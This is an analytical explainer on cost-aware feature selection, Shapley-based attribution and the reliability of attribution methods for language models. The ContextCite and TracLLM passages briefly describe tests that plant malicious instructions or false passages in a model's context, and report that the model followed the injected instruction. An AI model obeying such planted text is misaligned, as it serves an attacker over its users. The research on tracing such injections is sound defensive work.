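Erion and colleagues acknowledge that CoAI doesn't fully account for interactions, where having one feature changes the value of another. Their claim that it always yields the optimal model within a budget is therefore too strong. They also cite completeness to justify adding the scores, but completeness applies to the signed scores of a single prediction, and CoAI adds mean absolute scores. If two features always move the output by 5 points in opposite directions, their mean absolute scores add up to 10, even though together they never change the output.

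Recalculating the scores after each decision helps with copies. Recursive feature elimination starts with every feature, removes the one with the lowest ratio, retrains the model and computes new scores. In the example with scores of 5, 5 and 6, it removes one copy. The other copy then scores 10 and is kept in the next round. Erion and colleagues tested this method too, and it performed well but no better than the knapsack. The features in their data may not have been redundant enough for the difference to matter, or mistakes in the early rounds may have cancelled the benefit.

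### Negative scores and free features

A SAGE score can be negative, meaning the feature makes predictions worse on average. Suppose two features both score −2, but one costs 1 and the other costs 10. Dividing score by cost gives −2 and −0.2, so the more expensive feature ranks higher even though both are equally harmful. Taking absolute values gives 2 and 0.2, but then the cheaper harmful feature outranks a helpful feature that scores 1 and costs 1.

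The net form avoids this problem. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the two harmful features score −2.1 and −3, so both are rejected and the expensive one ranks last. An analyst using the ratio has to discard negative scores before dividing.

A negative local SHAP score means that a feature lowered the model's prediction, not that the feature is harmful. For example, an applicant with a clean payment record might have a score of −5 for late payments. If the record costs $2, dividing the score by the cost gives −2.5, but the record may still be an excellent purchase.

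The ratio is undefined for free features because it would require dividing by a cost of zero. It is sensible to take every free feature that helps and use the ratio only for the rest. CoAI can rank free features by adding a tiny artificial cost to each, but the size of the resulting ratios isn't meaningful. With an artificial cost of $0.001, for example, a feature that scores 0.1 has a ratio of 100, eight times that of the payment record.

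Very small costs cause a milder version of the same problem. If the payment record costs $1 instead of $2, its ratio doubles, while a $1 error in the price of the payslip check changes that check's ratio by about 5%. Such errors are likely because costs are often estimates. In the health-survey data, Erion and colleagues used the average price wherever a price was unavailable.

### Tests that share a cost

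One purchase often provides several features. Suppose a $20 blood test returns four values that each score 3, and another $20 test returns one value that scores 10. If the analyst divides each value's score by the full price of its test, each blood value gets 0.15 per dollar and the other value gets 0.5. But the blood test provides a total score of 12, or 0.6 per dollar, so it is the better purchase.

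CoAI handles group prices by adding up the scores within each group and running the knapsack on groups. The health-survey data had 27 groups, which became 118 columns after the software split categories such as sex into yes-or-no columns. The competing methods couldn't use group prices during training. Erion and colleagues corrected the cost of one afterwards and gave the other a generous upper bound on its performance, and CoAI still did better. Adding up scores within a group has the weakness described above, because two scores that offset each other both still count when their absolute values are added.

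Even when tests are separate, their total cost may not be the sum of their individual costs. In an ambulance, one person does the tasks in turn, so a 10-minute task and an 8-minute task take 18 minutes. In a large hospital, two people can do them at the same time, so both are finished in 10 minutes. CoAI assumes that costs add up, and Erion and colleagues say this assumption may need to be relaxed for hospitals.

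### Making expensive features meet a higher standard

Costs can also determine how much evidence a feature needs before an analyst accepts it. *Controlling Costs* (Yu, Witten and Bien, 2019) proposes a method called cheap knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original. The method builds knockoffs without using the outcome, so they can't add any information about the outcome. A feature with cost $c$ gets $c - 1$ knockoffs, and the method keeps the feature only if it has a stronger association with the outcome than all of them.

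An irrelevant feature is no better than its knockoffs, so its chance of being selected is $1/c$, where $c$ is its cost. That chance is $1/2$ for a cost of 2 and $1/9$ for a cost of 9. The expected waste is the chance of selection times the cost, which is 1 in both cases.

This property allows Yu and colleagues to limit the share of spending that goes to irrelevant features:

$$\text{wasted share} = \frac{\text{cost of the irrelevant features selected}}{\text{cost of all the features selected}}.$$

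The method produces a series of larger and larger sets, with an upper limit on the wasted share of each. All the limits hold at the same time with a chosen probability, so the analyst can look at the whole series before settling on a budget. CoAI has no comparable guarantee.

Yu and colleagues ran simulations with 30 features, 10 of them relevant, and allowed the limits to fail 20% of the time. When all the irrelevant features were expensive, the limits failed in 4% of 100 datasets, compared with 31% for an earlier knockoff method that ignores costs.

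They also predicted diabetes in a US health survey of 92,062 people, using features with costs from 2 for some demographic questions to 9 for laboratory tests. With two features allowed, cheap knockoffs selected sex and height, while the earlier method selected height and weight, which cost more and predicted less well. For a given number of features, though, cheap knockoffs tended to predict slightly worse, and its advantage came from selecting features with lower costs.

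The costs in this example were ratings that combined money, privacy and inconvenience. Yu and colleagues say the ratings came from medical experts, but Erion and colleagues say they came from an online survey of laypeople, and object that nobody knows how to add up such ratings or interpret the total. The scale of the costs matters even more for the number of knockoffs than it does for a ratio. Doubling every cost halves every ratio and leaves the ranking unchanged, but it raises the number of knockoffs from 1 to 3 for a feature that cost 2, and from 5 to 11 for one that cost 6.

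Copied features are a problem for this method too. It counts a feature as irrelevant if the feature adds no information once all the others are known, so both of the lender's income columns count as irrelevant, as in the earlier refitting example.

### Choosing tests for one case at a time

CoAI and cheap knockoffs choose one list of features for everyone, whereas active feature acquisition chooses features for each case separately, based on what is already known about that case. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) describes this as acquiring features in sequence to trade predictive performance against cost. *AFABench* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, lists costs beyond money, including delays, loss of privacy, the mental effort of answering questions and a robot's power use.

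Choosing tests for each patient individually can save money when different patients need different tests. Erion and colleagues emphasise the practical advantages of a fixed list. Staff know in advance what they must collect, and the total cost can't exceed the budget.

A local SHAP score normally requires the feature's value, so SHAP seems ill-suited to deciding which value to obtain next. In *Active feature acquisition via explainability-driven ranking*, Guney, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by computing scores only for training cases, whose values are all known. They rank each training case's features with SHAP or LIME, then train a second network to predict, from the features acquired so far, which remaining feature ranks highest. For a new case, this network picks one feature, receives its value and picks the next.

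The network sometimes selects the wrong feature, and the predictor then receives a combination that the original rankings would never have produced. A second stage of training therefore uses the features the network selects. Guney and colleagues report that this raised accuracy from 75.8% to 78.4% on CIFAR-10 photographs and from 62.5% to 69.8% on the Metabric dataset, but made no difference on another dataset. They conclude that the method matches or beats the best existing ones.

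Guney and colleagues show that acquiring features in the order of each case's true SHAP ranking beats existing methods at any fixed number of features, and they offer this as evidence that the rankings are a good guide. The result may exaggerate the rankings' value, because the true ranking depends on values that haven't been acquired yet. The choice of features alone can therefore reveal something about the answer, as the masks did in the removal tests described earlier. The trained network doesn't have this advantage, because it uses only the values already acquired.

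Guney and colleagues define the problem with a separate cost for each feature, and note that earlier methods typically assume identical costs. But their network learns to pick the highest-ranking feature whatever it costs, even if that feature costs $500 and the next costs $5. Their plots also show performance against the number of features or image patches rather than their total cost.

### Scoring a test that nobody has run

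*Active feature acquisition by prediction explanations* (Kukar, 2026) considers a doctor who has some initial results and can order one batch of further tests. The paper's method, AFA-SHAP, uses boosted trees that accept missing values. It computes SHAP scores for the incomplete case, including a score for each missing feature, and requests the missing features with the largest absolute scores.

Kukar hid some of the known values in each test case and compared AFA-SHAP with a fixed ranking based on the boosted trees' built-in importance measure. One of his ten datasets, on the diagnosis of 220 diseases, already lacked 82% of its values. The table shows each method's accuracy after it had acquired 10% of the missing features, as a fraction of the accuracy with nothing hidden. The last column shows the share of missing features that the fixed ranking needed to match AFA-SHAP.

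| Data | How values went missing | AFA-SHAP | Fixed ranking | Share needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine public datasets | at random | 0.88 | 0.85 | 14% |
| Nine public datasets | not at random | 0.87 | 0.78 | 18% |
| Diagnosis of 220 diseases | at random | 0.95 | 0.82 | 34% |
| Diagnosis of 220 diseases | not at random | 0.96 | 0.75 | 38% |

"Not at random" means that the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself or on something unobserved. The gains are largest for the diagnostic data, where different patients plausibly need different tests. But the two methods differ in whether they choose features separately for each case and in how they measure importance. Including a fixed ranking by mean absolute SHAP score would have separated the effects of these two differences. The budget was again a number of features, all with the same price.

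The score of a missing feature doesn't generally measure how much its value would be expected to change the prediction, although Kukar calls it a direct measure of this. Suppose a model predicts a 50% risk while a test result is missing, and 0% or 100% with equal chance once it is available. The prediction without the result equals the average prediction with it, so the missing feature scores zero, although the test would settle the diagnosis. Guney and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Beebe-Wang and colleagues that handles such cases better. It fills in plausible values from similar cases, computes SHAP scores for each version and acquires the feature whose score varies most.

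Greedy methods, which choose one feature at a time by looking only at the next step, also can't account for features that are informative together, as Valancius and colleagues point out in *Acquisition Conditioned Oracle for Nongreedy Active Feature Acquisition*. A greedy method would acquire neither of the two coin flips in the earlier example.

The cost of features also affects later explanations. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) observes that an explanation can rely only on the features someone has acquired, and gives a loan application as an example. If the lender doesn't buy an applicant's payment record, late payments can't appear among the reasons for refusal. The paper proposes adding explanation quality as a requirement when choosing which features to acquire.

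### Weighted Shapley values are not cost ratios

A cost-normalised score divides a feature's Shapley value, which is an average of its contributions, by the feature's cost. Some variants of the Shapley value change the weights inside that average instead, although their names can suggest that they adjust for cost. WeightedSHAP, which Yongchan Kwon and James Zou introduced in 2022, weights a feature's contribution according to how many other features are already known. Priority-aware Shapley values weight each ordering of the features so that high-priority features tend to come earlier or later.

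With the two copies of a signal worth 10, for example, the copy that comes first adds 10 and the other adds 0.

| Weighting | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders equal | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Only contributions made when nothing else is known | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Copy 1 comes first in three quarters of the orders | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Copy 1 always comes first | 10 | 0 | 10 |

None of the rows includes a price. The second row shows a possible result of weighting by the number of known features, and shows that such scores may not be complete. In the last two rows, the priority of the copies changes but the total stays at 10.

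An analyst can still use costs to set the priorities. If cheaper features always come first, each feature's score is what it adds to the cheaper features. The last row of the lender's table uses this rule. The payslip check scores 0 there, so the lender can see that it isn't worth $20. The scores are in units of prediction error, so the lender still has to compare them with the prices. The rule is also misleading for features that are only useful together. With the two coin flips, the cheaper one would score 0, and all the credit would go to the more expensive one.

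### When some errors cost more than others

A lender usually loses more by approving a borrower who defaults than by refusing one who would repay. Suppose an applicant wants $10,000, the lender would lose 75% of it in a default, and refusing an applicant who would repay forgoes $1,500. If the default risk is $p$, the expected cost is $7,500p$ for approval and $1,500(1-p)$ for refusal, so refusal is cheaper when the risk is above 16.7%.

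The size of a feature's score can then be a poor guide to its financial importance. The table shows two applicants for such a loan whose predicted risk changes when the lender sees their payment records. It assumes that the new predictions are correct.

| Risk before | Risk after | Change in output | Decision | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | +10 points | refuse, then refuse | $0 |
| 15% | 18% | +3 points | approve, then refuse | $120 |

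The larger change saves nothing because the lender would have refused anyway. The smaller change saves $120 because approving the second applicant has an expected cost of $1,350, while refusing has an expected cost of $1,230.

To credit features with such savings, an analyst can keep the Shapley formula and use the value function

$$v(S) = \text{expected cost with no features known} - \text{expected cost with } S \text{ known},$$

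where the lender takes the cheaper decision each time. This is SAGE with the cost of a decision as its loss. The scores are in dollars, so the analyst can compare them directly with acquisition costs, and $\lambda$ in the net form is simply 1. Redundant features still share the credit, so it is safer to calculate what one more feature would save given those already available.

For example, suppose an applicant's risk is 15% before the lender sees the payment record, and the record will change it to 10% or 20% with equal chance. Without the record, the lender approves at an expected cost of $1,125. With it, the lender either approves at 10% risk, with an expected cost of $750, or refuses at 20% risk, with an expected cost of $1,200. The average is $975, so the record saves an expected $150 for a price of $2. If the record could change the risk only to 14% or 16%, the lender would approve in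 either case, and the record would be worth nothing.

### Training a model on costs changes what its scores mean

A lender can take the costs into account after training, by moving the threshold for refusal. SHAP and LIME scores stay the same, because they explain the model's raw output. Alternatively, the lender can train the model to minimise the cost itself. Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, studied models of this second kind. For a loan of size $A$ and a predicted risk of $s$, most of these models minimise the average of

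$$y\,(1-s)\times 0.75A \;+\; (1-y)\,s\,C,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is the cost of refusing a good applicant. $C$ includes the lost revenue and an adjustment for lending the money to an average customer instead.

The output of such a model is no longer a plain estimate of the risk. For an applicant whose true risk is 30%, with the $10,000 loan and $1,500 cost used above, the expected loss is $2{,}250 - 1{,}200s$. This is lowest at $s = 1$, so training pushes the model toward predicting 100%. In general, the expected loss is a straight line in $s$, and its minimum is at 0 or 1.

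Bringing in costs can also change which features affect the output. Two applicants might both have a 20% risk of default, with one asking for $2,000 and the other for $20,000. Refusing either would cost the lender $1,500 if they were a good customer. Approval has an expected cost of $300 for the small loan and $3,000 for the large one, while refusal has an expected cost of $1,200 for both, so the best output is 0 (approve) for the small loan and 1 (refuse) for the large one. With the small loan as the baseline, loan size gets a score of +100 points, even though it has no effect on the risk. An applicant who read that score as a reason they were likely to default would be misled.

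### Less stable rankings in credit scoring

Ballegeer and colleagues compared four types of model with and without cost-sensitive training on four public credit datasets of 1,000 to 112,915 loans. In each cell of the table, the first number is for ordinary training and the second is for cost-sensitive training. Higher numbers are better. The middle column shows how much expected loss falls compared with predicting the average default rate for everyone. The last column shows how much the actual decisions save compared with approving everyone or refusing everyone, whichever is cheaper.

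| Model | AUC | Reduction in expected loss | Savings from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.837, 0.803 | 0.288, 0.554 | 0.475, 0.491 |
| Logistic regression | 0.783, 0.750 | 0.175, 0.513 | 0.343, 0.431 |
| Random forest | 0.821, 0.825 | 0.167, 0.141 | 0.449, 0.438 |
| Neural network | 0.834, 0.794 | 0.306, 0.504 | 0.469, 0.425 |

Cost-sensitive training greatly reduced the expected loss for every model type except the random forest, which uses costs differently. But expected loss rewards extreme predictions, and the savings from decisions improved for only two of the four model types. The differences in savings between models were not statistically significant. The predicted probabilities also became much less accurate. For the three model types other than the random forest, the mean squared error rose from 0.10–0.12 to 0.20–0.26, which is worse than the 0.143 from predicting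 the average default rate for everyone.

To test the explanations, Ballegeer and colleagues trained each model on 25 random samples of the data and computed SHAP and LIME scores for the same 300 applicants each time. They repeated this with eight default rates in the training data, from 1% to 30%. For each applicant, they divided the standard deviation of each feature's importance across the 25 models by the mean importance, then averaged these ratios over the features. They also measured how much the features' ranks varied, counting only features that reached the top ten at least once.

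SHAP and LIME importance values both varied more under cost-sensitive training, in all four datasets and at every default rate. For SHAP, the difference was statistically significant each time (p < 0.001). The variation rose steeply when defaults were rare, especially at 1% and 3%, and rose more for the cost-sensitive models. Feature rankings were also generally less stable under cost-sensitive training, though not consistently so for LIME in the smallest dataset. In that dataset and one other, SHAP's rankings did not become steadily less stable as defaults became rarer.

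The measure of variation can exaggerate how much instability matters in practice. A feature with an importance of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01 counts as ten times as unstable as one with an importance of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, although nobody would cite the first as a reason for refusal. The rankings are better evidence, but one dataset has only ten features, so counting only the top ten excludes none of them.

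Ballegeer and colleagues suggest that the instability arises because cost-sensitive models have to learn from the pattern of costs as well as the pattern of defaults. A few very expensive loans can then have a large influence, and chance determines whether they appear in a particular training sample. The loss function may be another cause. If training pushes predictions towards 0 or 1, the output changes steeply near the point where refusing a loan becomes cheaper than granting it. A small shift in that point between samples could then move an applicant from one extreme to the other and change all the scores.

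In either case, the scores may describe each of the 25 models correctly, because every sample produced a different model. The study compares retrained models, so it can't separate unstable explanations from unstable models. The consequence for an applicant is the same as in the earlier simulation of refused loans, where the main reason for refusal could depend on which version of the model the lender used.

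## Are attributions reliable for language models?

Unlike the lender's model, which produces one number from a fixed list of inputs, a language model reads a text of any length and writes an answer one token at a time. To score the words in a prompt, an analyst first has to choose which output to explain and decide what it means for a word to be missing.

One option is to explain the probability of the next token, which suits a one-word answer. For a longer answer, one can explain the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of each token's probability given everything before it. This is the probability of the exact wording, so a rephrased answer with the same meaning counts as a different output. Another option is to have the model write a new answer after each change to the prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer. This works even when only the model's text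 is available, but the results depend heavily on the similarity measure. By a simple count of shared words, "the drug is safe" has a similarity of 0.89 to "the drug is not safe" and only 0.22 to "the medicine poses no danger".

An analyst can remove a word by deleting it, replacing it with a placeholder or setting its numerical vector to zero. Deleting "not" from "the drug is not safe" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "drug" leaves an ungrammatical one. Placeholders and zeros create unusual inputs, as marginal removal does in tables. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a masking test as valid only if the model's training included masked text, which ordinary training on complete text does not.

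### Sentences that matter only in combination

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has to work out whether Alice is taller than Charlie. The model needs two sentences from its context, one stating that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. In another example, a planted instruction and a genuine news item both contain the release date of a television series, so the model can get the date from either one.

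Suppose the model gives the answer with a probability of 90% when it has enough information and 10% when it doesn't.

| | The answer requires both sentences | Either sentence is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with one sentence alone | 10% | 90% |
| Fall in probability after removing one sentence | 80 points | 0 |
| Shapley score of each sentence | 40 points | 40 points |

Testing each sentence alone misses the pair about heights, and removing one sentence at a time misses the two release dates. The Shapley formula credits the sentences in both cases but gives both pairs the same scores. The scores therefore don't show that suppressing the answer requires removing only one of the sentences about heights but both release dates. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) concludes that any single score for a token only approximates a more complicated set of interactions.

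Shapley scores also take many model calls to compute. With 200 passages, one random order takes 200 calls, so 50 orders take 10,000. *TokenShapley* (2025) avoids random sampling by computing exact Shapley values for a much simpler nearest-neighbour model that stands in for the language model. These values may still be inaccurate for the language model if the simpler model represents it poorly.

### TokenSHAP

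Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, score the tokens of a prompt using only the model's written answers:

1. Record the model's answer to the full prompt.
2. Make one shortened prompt for each token by leaving out only that token, and add a random sample of other combinations.
3. Get an answer to each shortened prompt and measure its similarity to the original answer. The measure compares the words in the two answers and gives rarer words more weight.
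4. For each token, subtract the average similarity for prompts without it from the average for prompts with it, then normalise the results.

These averages give every tested prompt equal weight, whereas the Shapley formula weights each combination according to its size, so the results are generally not Shapley values, even if the program tests every combination. Without a random sample, the method ranks tokens exactly as removing one at a time would. It then gives each of two words that can replace each other the same score as an irrelevant word.

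Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether those words scored lower than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for ratings from a language model, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores carry no information about the words, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap could be noise. The test doesn't depend on the scoring formula because the experimenters know which words they inserted, but a random word can also change a model's answer.

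Their other experiment compared scores from a sample of combinations with scores from all combinations, so it measured only sampling error. In the abstract, they also claim better agreement with human judgments, but neither experiment measured this.

### ContextCite

Many systems give a language model documents along with a question. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tries to find which sentences in those documents led to a particular statement in the answer. A sentence can lead to a statement without supporting it, for example when the model misreads the sentence and makes a false claim as a result.

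ContextCite makes random versions of the context by deleting each sentence with 50% probability. For each version, the language model calculates the probability of the original statement, which is quicker than writing a new answer. ContextCite converts each probability $p$ to a logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fits a linear model with one weight per sentence, which is that sentence's score. It uses the lasso, which sets most weights to zero, so it can work with fewer language model calls than there are sentences. In one example, 32 calls were enough for 98 sentences because only two sentences mattered much.

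A linear model can't represent interactions. If we ignore the lasso's penalty and use a large sample, each sentence in the table above gets a weight of about 2.2, whether the answer requires both sentences or either one is enough. When it requires both, the fitted model predicts a probability of 75% with both sentences, 25% with one and 4% with neither, while the true figures are 90%, 10% and 10%. The scores still separate the two relevant sentences from irrelevant ones, but they misstate the effect of removing one.

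Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They measured how far the statement's probability fell after they deleted the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random deletions. With 32 model calls, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. However, both measures rely on deleting sentences, as ContextCite does. They show that a small sample of deletions can predict the effects of others, but not whether deletion is a good definition of importance.

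Other checks were more independent. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the context and the model followed it, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time. This is a favourable case, since a single sentence determined the answer. Llama-3-8B also judged its own answers more accurately, and answered questions better, when it was given only the top-scoring sentences instead of the whole context. Part of that improvement may come simply from the shorter context.

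Wang and colleagues designed TracLLM for longer contexts. To find the five most important of 200 passages, it divides them into ten groups, scores the groups, keeps the five with the highest scores and splits each in half. It repeats the scoring, selection and splitting until each group contains one passage. It can also average only the largest 20% or so of a passage's contributions, because a sentence like "Alice is taller than Bob" contributes a lot only when another sentence needed for the answer is present. The resulting scores no longer add up to the total, but they make such sentences easier to find. TracLLM found 89% of the false passages planted in one test. An early round could still discard a group whose only useful passage needs to be combined with one from another discarded group.

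### Evaluations from 2026

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that a common pair of faithfulness tests favors methods that give larger scores. One test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and checks whether the model's predictions stay the same. The other removes each token with that probability and checks whether the predictions change. Suppose one method gives two tokens scores of 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.4. Both methods rank the tokens the same way, but the second has an advantage in both tests because, on average, it keeps four times as many tokens in the first and removes four times as many in the other.

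Their correction raises all of a method's scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens and $\pi$ is the same for every method. This preserves the ranking and equalises the expected number of words. With the correction, no method was consistently best at identifying words that are enough to preserve the predictions. Their own gradient-based method did well when the test removed the important words. The test still sets word vectors to zero, so it doesn't avoid unusual inputs.

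*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) also tests its scores by zeroing tokens in models including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Both studies use models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026, which neither study tested.

Removing text can also leave an answer unchanged because the model has memorized the information. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) observes this in generated biographies, where a model can reproduce plausible text from memory after a relevant sentence is removed. A small effect then shows that the model didn't need the sentence, though it may still have used it the first time. The study also finds that word-matching attribution methods do better when the test measures similarity by a cosine score, because both reward shared words. TokenSHAP's word-based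 measure may have a similar bias.

### Scores under a token budget

Language models process text in tokens and providers charge by the token, so a natural way to shorten a context is to rank its parts by score per token. This favors short fragments. A 40-token sentence that scores 8 has 0.2 per token, while a 4-token fragment that scores 1 has 0.25 and ranks higher. Dividing by length has the same faults as dividing by any other cost, and the ranking also depends on how the analyst splits the text. If a 20-token sentence accounts for the whole score of a 200-token paragraph, it has ten times the paragraph's score per token. Splitting the text further could separate "8 mg" from the words that identify it as a dose.

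Measuring the scores also uses tokens. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* points out that the value of measuring must exceed its cost. ContextCite's 32 calls each contain about half the context, so together they process as much text as 16 calls with the full context. If the scores then make it possible to halve the context, it takes 32 further uses of the shortened version to save as many tokens as the measurement used.

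*Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) computes scores with much less computation by using a separate network of 3 million parameters. The network estimates how useful any set of sentences is for a question, and the method uses these estimates to approximate Shapley values from 50 random orders of the sentences. Training pushed the scores of sentences that people had labelled as evidence for the answer above the rest. The scores therefore estimate which sentences a person would choose as evidence, and don't describe how the language model that later reads the text reaches its answer.

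The program keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring sentences and doesn't divide scores by length, so a long sentence counts the same toward the limit as a short one. The table shows how often GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, gave exactly the right answer when each method aimed to keep half of the context. It compares the program with BM25, a standard search method that matches words, and two trained pruning systems.

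| Questions | Full context | Shapley Context Pruning | Provence | LLMLingua-2 | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 79.1% | 77.4% | 75.6% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 85.9% | 85.2% | 78.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| MuSiQue | 53.3% | 46.6% | 46.3% | not given | 37.2% |

Shapley Context Pruning kept slightly more tokens than Provence and LLMLingua-2 in every comparison, and the extra tokens account for an unknown part of its lead. Chen and colleagues ran each test only once. The MuSiQue result in the table comes from a network that they trained on a different dataset. Networks trained on MuSiQue's own labels ranked the labelled sentences very well, but the model then answered at most 44.1% of questions correctly. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which mark whole paragraphs, including sentences with no evidence. Agreement with human labels was therefore a poor guide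 to what helped the model.

They also compare the Shapley formula with removing one sentence at a time. In an example with two sentences that both give a drug's new dose, removal gives scores of 0 and 0.1, while the Shapley estimates are 0.7 and 0.8. The higher Shapley scores protect the dose from deletion, but a program that keeps both sentences includes the dose twice. On ordinary data the two methods performed almost equally well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.784 and 0.779 on HotpotQA.

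Selecting passages as a set accounts for their interactions more directly than ranking them. *RepoShapley* (2026) selects sets of snippets for code completion, where some snippets help only alongside others and some do harm when they conflict.

### Do scores for internal features match measured effects?

Researchers also use "feature" to mean a direction in a language model's internal activity, rather than an input. Sparse autoencoders find these directions, each of which ideally represents one concept. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attribution scores identify the internal features that affect a model's output. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder that splits the activity of one layer into 32,768 features.

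Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a sentence from a film review was labelled positive or negative, using the internal features at its last token. A linear probe that used all the features was right 76.1% of the time, and a small neural network that used 116 of them was right 73.5%. The researchers then scored the features' contributions to each probe's output and averaged the signed scores over 2,000 sentences.

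To measure effects, researchers increased one internal GPT-2 feature at the last token, ran the rest of the model from the altered activity, and recorded the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They calculated two rank correlations between scores and effects for the same 116 features. The importance correlation compares sizes and ignores signs, while the direction correlation keeps the signs.

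| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe's weight | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Neural network | Size of the probe's weights | −0.01 | not applicable |

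An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports four significant results out of eight for the linear probe, but this counts one result three times because the three methods in the top row give identical scores for a linear model. Only two of the four distinct results were significant. In ten smaller tests with 20 random features each, no results remained significant, but 20 features are too few to detect a moderate correlation reliably.

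For the neural network, the attribution methods' rankings correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but at most 0.28 with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that they find the features with real effects. The data support this, but they don't show that SHAP misdescribed the probes. The scores explain a probe's output, while the effects are changes in GPT-2's output. A probe can use an internal feature that varies with sentiment even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose the next word. The researchers chose this mismatch to test the scores against the language model itself.

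The weak results for direction have another likely cause. For a linear probe with weight $w_j$, averaging the signed SHAP scores of feature $j$ gives

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j),$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average in the 2,000 sentences and $\mu_j$ its average in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection, so the difference is close to zero and its sign is mostly chance. If $w_j = 2$ and the averages are 0.50 and 0.52, the score is −0.04, but a background average of 0.48 would make it +0.04. This is the cancellation of signed averages described earlier. It would weaken the result for direction even if every sentence's scores described the probe perfectly, and it may explain why the probe's plain weights did much better.

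### Importance and direction can favour different scores

Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared the averaged scores with SHAP scores for individual sentences. For each of 100 sentences, they set one feature at a time to zero and measured the effect. Individual scores at first seemed to match these effects far better, partly because zeroing an inactive feature has no effect and individual scores reflect which features are active. The table therefore shows average correlations for active features only.

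| Probe | Comparison | Individual scores | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Importance | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Linear | Direction | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network | Importance | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Neural network | Direction | 0.09 | −0.44 |

Individual scores were better for measuring direction and averaged scores for measuring importance, although the difference in importance was significant only for the neural network. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that researchers should test importance and direction separately. For direction, the averaged scores were a weak comparison, because their signs are nearly arbitrary and their correlations were only 0.14 and 0.09.

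In a further test, the researchers either deleted the only emotional word from a sentence or added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of deletions and 70% of additions. They then checked whether the internal features with high scores were the ones whose activity had changed. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 at chance, was 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions.

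The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The position of the edit may also matter, because added words came at the end of the sentence, where they read the features, while deleted words could be anywhere. Averaged scores, which are the same for every sentence, also reached 0.79 for additions, so SHAP's success there doesn't show that it located the change in a particular sentence.

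These correlations come from one small model, one layer and one task, so they don't show how accurate scores for words or passages are. An analyst who scores passages can also avoid the mismatch between probe and model by changing the text and rerunning the model that wrote the answer on the changed text. The warning about agreement between methods still applies to ordinary inputs, because methods with similar formulas tend to agree whether or not they are right.
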